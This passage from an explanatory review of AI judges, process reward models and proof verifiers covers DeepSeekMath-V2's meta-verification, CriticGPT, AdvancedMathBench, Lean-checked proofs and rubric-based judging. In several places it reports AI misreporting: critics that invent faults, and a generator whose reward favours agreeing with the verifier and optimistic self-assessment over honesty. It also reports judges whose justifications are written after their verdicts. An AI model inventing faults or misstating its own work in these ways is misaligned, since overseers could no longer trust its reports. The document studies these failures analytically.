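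The judges tended to place the error too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike suggest that they stop at the first step that looks suspicious. When a judge reported an error, the step it named was within two steps of the correct one 76–81% of the time, so a person could still use the report to know roughly where to look. o4-mini missed more altered steps when they were mostly in words than when they were full of mathematical symbols.

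The researchers also tested whether the judges could detect missing steps. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps in a chain and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps missing, the judges' average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3. The reference ratings, which GPT-4.1 produced using the original chain and a list of the deleted steps, averaged 2.2. The judges also agreed only weakly with the reference on which chains were more complete, with rank correlations of at most 0.33.

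The size of this gap depends on GPT-4.1's reference ratings, which no person checked. Some deletions may also do little harm, because a reader can easily fill in a missing line of algebra. But the weak correlations are a problem for using such ratings to decide which chains to trust.

### Critiques of each step

A written critique can explain what is wrong with a step, which a score alone can't do. One ProcessBench problem asks for an angle with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then claimed that cos θ = cos (180° − θ). In its critique, QwQ tried θ = 30°, found that the two cosines have opposite signs, and identified the claim as the first wrong step. A person or another program can check that reason, and the model that wrote the solution can use it to correct the error.

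Newer process reward models write an analysis of each step before labelling it. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), GenPRM introduced this design in 2025. *PRO-Step* adapts it to questions that require retrieving documents, where the judge must check both the logic of a step and whether the documents support it.

*GPRM* (2026), from November, also lets the judge look ahead. Its analysis covers whether the step is correct in itself, whether it serves the goal of the problem, and whether later steps use it reasonably. It ends with a marker for correct or incorrect, which a program converts into a label. Hindsight could help a judge notice that a later step quietly uses a different number. But a system that wants to choose its next step while solving a problem must first extend every candidate into a complete solution, which adds to the cost. (A written verdict can also contradict the reasons before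 it.)

Critiques can improve an answer without training any model. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) has one model write a solution and a second, usually stronger, model criticise each step. The first model then uses the critique to rewrite its solution, and the cycle repeats up to four times. Chen compared this method with two others. One was a version of Reflexion in which the same critic commented only on the final answer, and the other was a vote over five solutions. In the main test, both models were versions of GPT-5.4, with the critic set to reason for longer.

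| Method | GPQA | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no critique | 92.8% | 26.7% | – |
| Vote over five answers | 89.9% | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Critique of the final answer | 86.4% | 80.0% | 37.9% |
| Critique of each step | 94.9% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

Critiques of each step beat critiques of the final answer by 8.5 to 12.1 points across all three test sets. That consistency is encouraging, but each figure comes from a single run, and Chen reports results for the number of rounds that worked best on each test. On GPQA, one round lowered accuracy to 87.9%, and the final gain over a single answer was about four questions out of 198.

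The 63-point gain on AIME is doubtful. If a single answer is right 26.7% of the time, five answers should include a right one for at most about 79% of the questions, yet the vote among them scored 88.9%. A single run of 30 questions can't produce a score of 88.9% either. The baseline was probably measured under different conditions, so the vote is the better comparison, and critique beat it by only about one point.

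Chen argues that critique helps when the critic is much better at the task than the writer, and reports a correlation of 0.90 between this difference in ability and the gain from critique. The AIME result doesn't fit, because Chen lists the same 26.7% for the writer and the critic. A better critic could also lower the writer's score. GLM-5.1 scored 86.2% on GPQA alone, but with GLM-5.1 as its critic, Nemotron-3-Super fell from 79.2% to 61.1% at best.

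None of these experiments compares written critiques with a trained process reward model, so they don't measure what a written critique adds beyond a score. A fairer test would give both judges the same solutions and the same amount of computation, and use the step scores to decide where the model writing the solution should start again. For programs, a different method may work best. Chen found that open models scored lower on programming problems with critique than without it, and suggests combining critique with running the code, since many bugs appear only when the code runs.

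## DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checking of mathematical proofs

In November 2025 DeepSeek released a model specialised in mathematical proofs, which usually have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model first learned to judge proofs and then to write proofs that it would itself accept. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. Judging other models' proofs remains harder. In a July 2026 test with 888 proofs, no model had a balanced F1 above 65.1 when it also had to give the right reasons.

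### Critics that invent faults

Training a critic to find faults can also teach it to report faults that don't exist. OpenAI had this problem with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kind of critique they rated highly.

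CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the planted bug and more likely to contain a false claim, and McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance between the two would be best for training. When people edited CriticGPT's drafts, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims.

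### Grading the proof and the criticism

To train a verifier for proofs, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems and had a DeepSeek model write and revise candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs on a three-level scale:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

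The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, then lists any issues and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is

reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|)

F is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A verifier that follows the format but gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns half the full reward.

This reward does not depend on the verifier's reasons. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 4, and the experts score it 0. A verifier that also scores it 0, but cites a nonexistent gap in step 2, earns the full reward. Training could therefore produce a verifier with accurate scores and invented criticisms.

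DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which checks whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to reproduce their grades. The meta-verifier gives 0 if every reported issue is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if all of them hold and the score fits them. This grade, M, becomes another factor in the verifier's reward:

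reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M

The verifier would now get no reward for reporting the imaginary gap in step 2. Checking a reported issue is also easier than finding one, because the report already gives its location.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these grades, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. The meta-verifier is also instructed to accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. The higher grade is therefore evidence that the verifier invents fewer errors, not that it misses fewer. The unchanged accuracy of the scores supports this reading, since a verifier that missed fewer errors should have scored proofs more accurately.

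### Rewards for honest self-assessment

DeepSeek then trained a generator, starting from the verifier's weights, to write proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. (Prompted self-correction had shown a similar weakness.) They therefore made part of the reward depend on the assessment. The generator writes a proof, analyses it in the verifier's format and gives it a score s′. The verifier then scores the proof s and grades the analysis M. The total reward is

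R = F × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × S)

S = (1 − |s′ − s|) × M

S, the self-assessment reward, is the product of two factors. One measures how close the generator's score is to the verifier's, and the other measures whether the issues the generator reports are real. The table shows six cases in which the format is correct.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's assessment | From the proof | From the assessment | Total |
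|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scores it 0 and reports real flaws | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Calls it perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 and reports real flaws | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Calls it perfect | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Calls it perfect | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Scores it 0 and invents flaws | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator accurately reports its flaws and 0 if the generator calls it perfect. Only the gap between the two scores penalizes the false claim, because missing errors doesn't lower an analysis's meta-verification grade. A good proof still earns a much higher reward than an honest report of a bad one, so the generator does best to find and fix flaws before it answers.

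The scheme rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof and scores the proof 1. The generator receives a reward of 1.00 if it also scores the proof 1, and 0.76 if it reports the flaw and scores the proof 0.

When a generator is unsure of its proof, the reward also slightly favours an optimistic assessment. A generator might give its proof a 40% chance of being perfect and a 60% chance of being worthless. Calling it perfect earns an average of 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 from the assessment. Calling it worthless would earn 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144, but only if the generator can also identify the real flaws. If its analyses of bad proofs average a grade of 0.6, that figure falls to 0.086, and calling the proof perfect earns more.

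### Labels from repeated verification

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Experts took longer and longer to label such proofs, so DeepSeek replaced them with a procedure that relies on repeated checks:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof a set number of times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of them agree with it.
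3. A program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If the meta-verifier confirms no problem in any analysis, the label is 1. Proofs that fit neither rule go to experts, or DeepSeek discards them.

Suppose six of eight analyses find no errors in a proof, and the other two score it 0 because step 4 divides by zero. A majority vote would label the proof correct. This procedure labels it 0 if the meta-verifier confirms both reports and the rule requires two confirmed reports. Training on that label can teach the next verifier to catch an error that the current one usually misses.

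The new labels train an improved verifier, which trains a better generator, and the cycle repeats. In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure supplied all the labels. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure. However, if every analysis misses a flaw, the procedure labels the proof 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw.

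### Contest results

For the contests, the final generator both wrote and judged the proofs. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the analyses that had found problems, and repeated this until one proof passed all 64 analyses or 16 rounds had passed. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. On other tests, only DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

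| Test | Problems | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved (83.3% of points) |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit on another (73.8%) |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | Experts | 11 solved, minor errors in the other (98.3%) |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
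| Problems at the level of China's high-school league | 91 | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| IMO 2024 shortlist | 31 | Own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The expert grades are good evidence that the system could write correct proofs. The comparison on the 91 league-level problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek trained its generator to satisfy this verifier and its predecessors, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training. The shortlist result has a similar weakness, because it shows that revision made the proofs more acceptable to the verifier, but experts would have to grade them to determine how much more correct they became.

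The contest results also provide some evidence about the verifier. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and when a proof fell short, the generator usually identified the real problems in it. Users would most want to know how many flawed proofs also passed all 64 checks, but Shao and colleagues do not report this.

### AdvancedMathBench

A broader test of proof checking needs proofs from many models and labels from people outside the companies that built those models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs of problems from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams and textbooks. Its expert annotators kept reading after minor errors, whereas those of ProcessBench stopped at the first error.

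One proof is meant to show that, among smooth closed curves with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 defines a direction to the right of the curve but then uses a formula for the left. The experts marked this as a recoverable error, because changing a sign fixes it. Step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists and concludes that it must be the circle. The experts marked this as a fatal error, because the method shows only that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle. A judge that rejects the proof but mentions only the sign error reaches the right verdict and misses the fatal error.

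Kong and colleagues scored each model on its verdicts alone and on its verdicts and reasons together. For the combined score, another model compared the reasons with the experts' notes, and its grades matched human grades in 96.7% of cases. The table gives the results for six of the 11 models. GPT-5.5-xhigh is GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | True positive rate, verdict only | True negative rate, verdict only | True negative rate, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
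|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected far more invalid proofs, but its true negative rate fell from 73.3 to 55.1 when its reasons were also graded. A correct rejection scores 1 if its reasons fully match the experts' notes, 0.75 if they match on the main points and 0.5 if they match poorly. GPT-5.5-xhigh's correct rejections averaged about 0.75 (55.1/73.3). Its reasons could have matched on the main points every time, or matched fully in half the cases and poorly in the other half.

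These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated checks by one model, Intern-S2-Preview, had disagreed, and removed those that were easy to judge. The standard for validity is also strict. A proof counts as incorrect even if its only fault is a recoverable error, such as a slip of notation. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 proofs that the experts considered valid, and in 94 of them it treated a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Other experts might have drawn the line between valid and invalid proofs elsewhere.

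GPT-5.5-xhigh's acceptance of invalid proofs is harder to excuse than its rejection of valid ones. It accepted 112 invalid proofs, of which 74 contained faulty reasoning and 25 had structural problems, such as an incomplete argument, even though it rarely made structural errors in its own proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). The quality of their proofs was barely correlated with their balanced F1 (0.21), partly because the models that wrote the best proofs also rejected more valid ones.

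The benchmark does not include DeepSeekMath-V2, or newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, but Kong and colleagues did test the idea of rewarding a verifier for its reasons. They trained one version of Intern-S2-Preview with a reward for correct verdicts only and another with a reward for reasons as well, then tested both on 94 held-out proofs. Rewarding reasons raised the true negative rate from 67.3% to 72.1%, with almost no change in the true positive rate. Their reward is based on comparing the reasons with experts' notes, so unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier it also penalises missed errors. If about half the proofs were invalid, the gain amounts to only two or three more proofs correctly rejected, which is small for a test of this size.

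### The help of a reference solution

Judges in AdvancedMathBench checked proofs without seeing a correct one. A reference solution can make the task much easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that with a reference, the best cheap open models agreed with human pass/fail grades about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost.

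Awarding partial credit is harder than passing or failing a proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked judges to grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them.

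The set has only 48 proofs, and most of the 14 models compared are older ones. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed more closely with the experts when they had no reference solution, because they often failed to follow the one supplied. New theorems usually have no reference solution, so the lower figures, obtained without one, are the relevant ones for research.

### Requiring a unanimous verdict

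Users can reduce false acceptances by asking for several verdicts and accepting a proof only if all are favourable. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with a majority vote and found that the vote barely helped. If a verifier notices a certain flaw in only 30% of its passes, a majority would approve the proof in most sets of eight passes. The unanimous rule would approve it only if all eight passes missed the flaw, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%, if the passes are independent.

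The rule also rejects more valid proofs. Take a verifier that accepts 95% of valid proofs and 45% of invalid ones in a single pass. With eight independent passes, the shares that receive a unanimous verdict are

valid: 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

invalid: 0.45⁸ ≈ 0.2%

If 40 of 100 proofs are valid, one pass would accept 38 valid and 27 invalid proofs. Eight passes would accept about 27 valid proofs and almost certainly no invalid ones. A mathematician who wants to trust every accepted proof might prefer eight passes, even though they would accept about 11 fewer valid proofs.

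Passes by the same model are not independent, however, because the model misses some kinds of flaw every time. Suppose that 40 of 100 invalid proofs contain such a flaw, and that each of the other 60 has a one-in-twelve chance of being accepted on any pass. A single pass then accepts an average of 40 + 5 = 45 of the 100, as before. Eight passes still accept the same 40, because repetition removes only the errors that the verifier sometimes catches.

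This follows from a general inequality. Let q be the chance that one pass accepts a particular proof, which varies between proofs. If the passes differ only by chance, the share of proofs that all eight passes accept is the average of q⁸. That is at least the eighth power of the average q, which is the figure for independent passes. The inequality also applies to valid proofs, so shared judgement makes the rule reject fewer of them too.

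Kong and colleagues used eight passes in the final version of their trained verifier, and the change was far smaller than independence would predict.

| | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight passes, if they were independent | 19% | Over 99.9% |
| Eight passes, as measured | 79.4% | 85.0% |

A single pass accepted 23% of the invalid proofs, and requiring all eight passes to accept a proof reduced this to 15%. The rule was worth using because it lowered the true positive rate by only two points, but eight favourable verdicts from this verifier were not much stronger evidence than one.

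Checking a different part of the proof in each pass can help. Huang and colleagues had a verifier read the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stop as soon as it found an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's true negative rate on 1,000 olympiad-level proofs rose from about 66% to 81.6%, while its true positive rate fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. They also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers to the six problems of IMO 2025. Its human-graded score rose from 13 to 22 out of 42. Checking the whole proof 12 times instead raised the score only to 17 and used more tokens.

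Some of the proofs that this method seemed to reject wrongly did contain errors. Huang and colleagues reread 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the benchmark's graders had marked correct. Nine contained critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were groundless. For Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were groundless. A strict rule therefore suits a strong verifier much better than a weak one, which will often object to good proofs.

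Meta-verification is a way to be strict without accepting groundless objections. OSVerify, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, splits a proof into parts, searches each one for errors, and has a validator check every reported error 16 times. It rejects the proof if the validator confirms any of these errors often enough. On research-level proofs, with at most 5% of valid ones rejected, a vote by gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs. OSVerify rejected 58.0% with the same model, and 62.3% after the validator was trained. The researchers set the rejection thresholds on the test proofs, so these figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods.

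They also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed, though the main results still held after the mistakes were corrected. In another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that had been missed by people and in 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant avoids shared blind spots by using fixed rules instead of judgement. In Lean, the best-known one, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results, and rejects any that doesn't, however persuasive it is.

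Writing such proofs used to be the main obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for a single Putnam problem. The cost has since dropped sharply. Epoch AI describes ProofBench as a set of graduate-level problems with proofs checked by Lean. According to Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), four systems had reached 100% on it by late October 2026. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about six minutes and cost about 56 cents per problem.

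Lean can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a function encoding the prime numbers, except some trivial ones, lie on a certain line. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays close to a known estimate. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

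The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted earlier that month:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A computer can answer the second and third questions and help with the fourth, for instance by running a separately written checker. People have to answer the first, because no program can determine what mathematicians meant by the Riemann hypothesis. But they only have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, not the 17 million lines of proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so no one had to write one for this proof.

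On the day of the confirmation, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Each reported problem needs its own check, as in meta-verification, and the proof could still have been wrong if readers had found none.

Formal checking also does not explain why a theorem is true. Mathematicians want to know which ideas make a proof work and where else those ideas apply, and this is not clear from a Lean file of this size. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported a few days later that the proof still lacked both a full exposition that people could follow and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem.

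For less famous problems, the weak point is the formal statement, because someone has to translate each problem into Lean and may make a mistake. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean. If the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof that a − b is never negative, even though the intended claim, about ordinary subtraction, is false.

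Translation errors can also make hard problems easy, so they may be especially common among the problems that a system appears to solve. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate competition problems and a small model to prove the resulting statements. A checking procedure flagged about 12% of the solved statements as unfaithful to the original problems. On AIME 2025, the small model solved fewer than a tenth of the statements, and the procedure flagged 87.5% of the ones it solved.

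Developers often ask language models to make this comparison too, and the models disagree. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), one system produced 154 translations that compiled without an error and that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as faithful. GPT-5.2 rejected 32 of them.

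## When a judge's reasons and verdict disagree

A judge can contradict itself. It may write that an answer lacks something the task requires and then pass the answer anyway, or score one answer higher but prefer the other in a direct comparison. Judges' reasons match their verdicts more often when they give the verdict first. But reasons written after a verdict can't have produced it, and a judge whose reasons and verdict agree can still be wrong.

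### From rubric to reward

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared ways of instructing a judge that marks open-ended medical and scientific answers. Each question has its own rubric, in which every criterion has a weight. The weight is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria that the judge marks true) / (sum of the positive weights)

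Suppose a user asks about iron tablets. The rubric gives 5 points for stating both the dose and when to see a doctor, gives 3 points for mentioning that the tablets can upset the stomach, and subtracts 2 points for false information. If the judge marks the first and last criteria true, the reward is (5 − 2)/(5 + 3) = 0.375. If it marks only the last true, the reward is −2/8 = −0.25.

The judge usually writes a short critique with each verdict, but the formula uses only the verdict. If a judge wrote that the answer never mentions a doctor but still marked the first criterion true, the model would receive all 5 points.

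To find such contradictions, Zhang and colleagues used a second model, gpt-oss-120b, as an auditor. It reads the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and applies three rules:

- A "true" verdict needs a critique that supports every required part of the criterion.
- A "false" verdict needs a critique that identifies at least one part as missing, wrong or insufficient.
- A critique that is too vague to support the verdict counts as inconsistent.

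The auditor would flag the judge in the example. But if the answer did mention a doctor, and the judge said it didn't and marked the criterion false, the critique would support the verdict even though both were wrong. Meta-verification also checks whether the reported fault exists.

### Critique first or verdict first

Zhang and colleagues tested three formats for the judge's output: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. They used two judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger gpt-oss-20b, to train two models with fewer than two billion parameters each. They trained each model with each judge, separately on medical and scientific questions, for a total of eight settings.

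In seven of the eight settings, critiques supported verdicts more often when the verdict came first. Verdict-first judging also gave the most accurate verdicts in five settings. It was more lenient than critique-first judging, with a higher true positive rate and a lower true negative rate.

Models trained with verdict-first judging had the best or joint best score in 12 of 16 test comparisons, but the benefit came almost entirely from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. With that judge, the trained models averaged 0.341 when the critique came first and 0.359 when the verdict came first. With gpt-oss-20b, the two averages differed by less than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it.

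Their check on a larger model is less encouraging than they make it sound. When Qwen2.5-7B was both the judge and the model being trained, verdict-first judging did better in three of four comparisons, by at most 0.009, and worse in the fourth, by 0.035.

All these measures also depend on gpt-oss-120b. It audited the critiques, graded the trained models, and was one of three models whose majority vote supplied the "correct" verdicts, so errors it consistently misses could affect every result.

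### A reason or a justification

A language model writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after a verdict cannot influence it. Once the model has written "false", it only has to write a justification for that verdict. This makes the higher consistency less impressive. A developer could raise the consistency of almost any judge by having another model write a plausible defence of each verdict.

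A critique written after the verdict can't improve the training reward either, because the reward uses only the verdict. If verdict-first judging trains better models than verdict-alone judging, the cause must be chance or the instruction to explain the verdict afterwards, which may change the verdict.

A critique written before the verdict can be a reason for it, but the order does not prove that it is. The judge may already favour a verdict before it writes anything, just as Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the first token of a chain. Researchers could test this by changing the critique and checking whether the verdict changes, as Nwadike and colleagues suggest for chains of thought. The verdict would never change in the verdict-first format, because it is written before the critique.

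The distinction is less clear for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. If it writes a chain before its reply, its reasons may be in that chain, so the order of the reply should matter less, which would fit its results.

A judge's justification can be useful even if it doesn't reflect what produced the verdict. A person who reads that an answer omits when to see a doctor can check whether it does. But the justification is a poor guide to how the judge will treat the next answer, because the verdict may have depended on something else.

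### Accurate verdicts and useful rewards

Training on more accurate verdicts did not always produce better models. Zhang and colleagues also had judges rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. gpt-oss-20b's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, yet models trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Across both judges, critiques agreed with the ratings less often than with the true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings.

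The likely explanation is that GRPO trains a model only on differences in reward between answers to the same question. Suppose two answers each partly meet a criterion. A true-or-false judge may fail both, so the model learns nothing about which is better. Ratings of 3 and 7 give them different rewards, which helps even if the correct ratings are 5 and 8. In all eight settings, ratings reduced the share of answer pairs with equal rewards.

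However, the accuracy figures are not fully comparable. A wrong true/false verdict gets no credit, while a rating one point away from the reference gets 90%. The two formats also have different answer keys, because the reference ratings are averages from three models. Six of the seven gains from ratings were below 0.02, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

### The right diagnosis and the wrong mark

A judge can identify an error and then deduct the wrong number of marks for it. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. They gave four judges a transcription of each answer with a marking scheme, and told them to analyse the steps before giving a mark.

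One student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Gemini awarded marks for later steps because they followed from the wrong function. Another student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before concluding it was geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini noted both faults but gave the answer 10 marks out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

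An auditor looking for contradictions might pass both critiques, because Gemini's marks are consistent with its policy of giving generous credit for work that followed an error. That policy conflicts with the marking scheme, under which the first student's mistake invalidated the later proof.

Mao and colleagues also had smaller language models write 224 student-style solutions to the same problems, which experts graded in the same way. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the expert's mark and how often it was off by at least two marks.

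| Judge | Students: exact | Students: wrong by 2 or more | Models: exact | Models: wrong by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the student answers, 82% of the marks were identical and none differed by two or more. Ambiguity in the marking scheme therefore explains little of the judges' error.

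The researchers examined 64 answers on which Gemini and the experts differed by at least two marks. In 26, they disagreed about how heavily to penalise a mistake. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved missing or unusual working. The researchers did not count how often Gemini had named the key error, so the two examples show that this failure happens but not how common it is.

They think student answers are harder to mark because students make more varied and less predictable mistakes. On their measure of predictability, the steps in students' errors scored 0.11 and those in models' errors 0.33. Untidy presentation does not seem to be the main problem. They rewrote 72 badly marked answers in a standard style, and Gemini still misjudged 64 of them by two marks or more. When they told Gemini to verify the work first, its share of large errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. A benchmark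 that contains only model-written solutions can therefore make a judge look much better than it would be at marking students' work.

### Scores and preferences that conflict

A judge's verdicts can contradict one another even when each matches its own critique. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of contradiction. In one, an answer gets the higher score but loses the direct comparison. The other is a circular preference, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

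For an example of the first kind, suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 30% | 0% |
| Most likely score | 3 | 4 |
| Average score | 3.9 | 3.6 |

If the judge reports its most likely score, B gets the higher mark. But it may prefer A when it sees the two together, since A has a good chance of being excellent. TrustJudge instead uses the average, with each score s weighted by its probability p(s):

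score = Σ s × p(s)

This puts A ahead, as the comparison did. TrustJudge also has the judge score out of 100, which separates answers that would get the same score out of 5.

A judge's preferences can be circular. Suppose a judge compares three explanations of why the sky is blue. It prefers A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. Each reason may be true, but no ranking fits all three preferences.

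Most of the ranking contradictions that Wang and colleagues found involved ties. For instance, a judge might call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. Many ties come from the usual way of avoiding bias towards whichever answer comes first, in which the judge compares each pair in both orders and a program records a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds each answer's probabilities of winning in the two orders. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, while B's chances in those comparisons are 30% and 50%. The usual method records a tie, but TrustJudge gives A 1.05 and B 0.80, so A wins. In the sky example, this would not break the circle if the judge were confident of all three preferences.

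With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, TrustJudge reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs, including cases where only one of the two methods gave a tie. The share of five-answer groups with a ranking contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with human-checked preferences rose much less, from 80.4% to 81.6%. Part of that gain may come from the scoring rule, which counted a tie as wrong whenever the reference preferred one answer, so breaking ties at random would also have corrected some verdicts.

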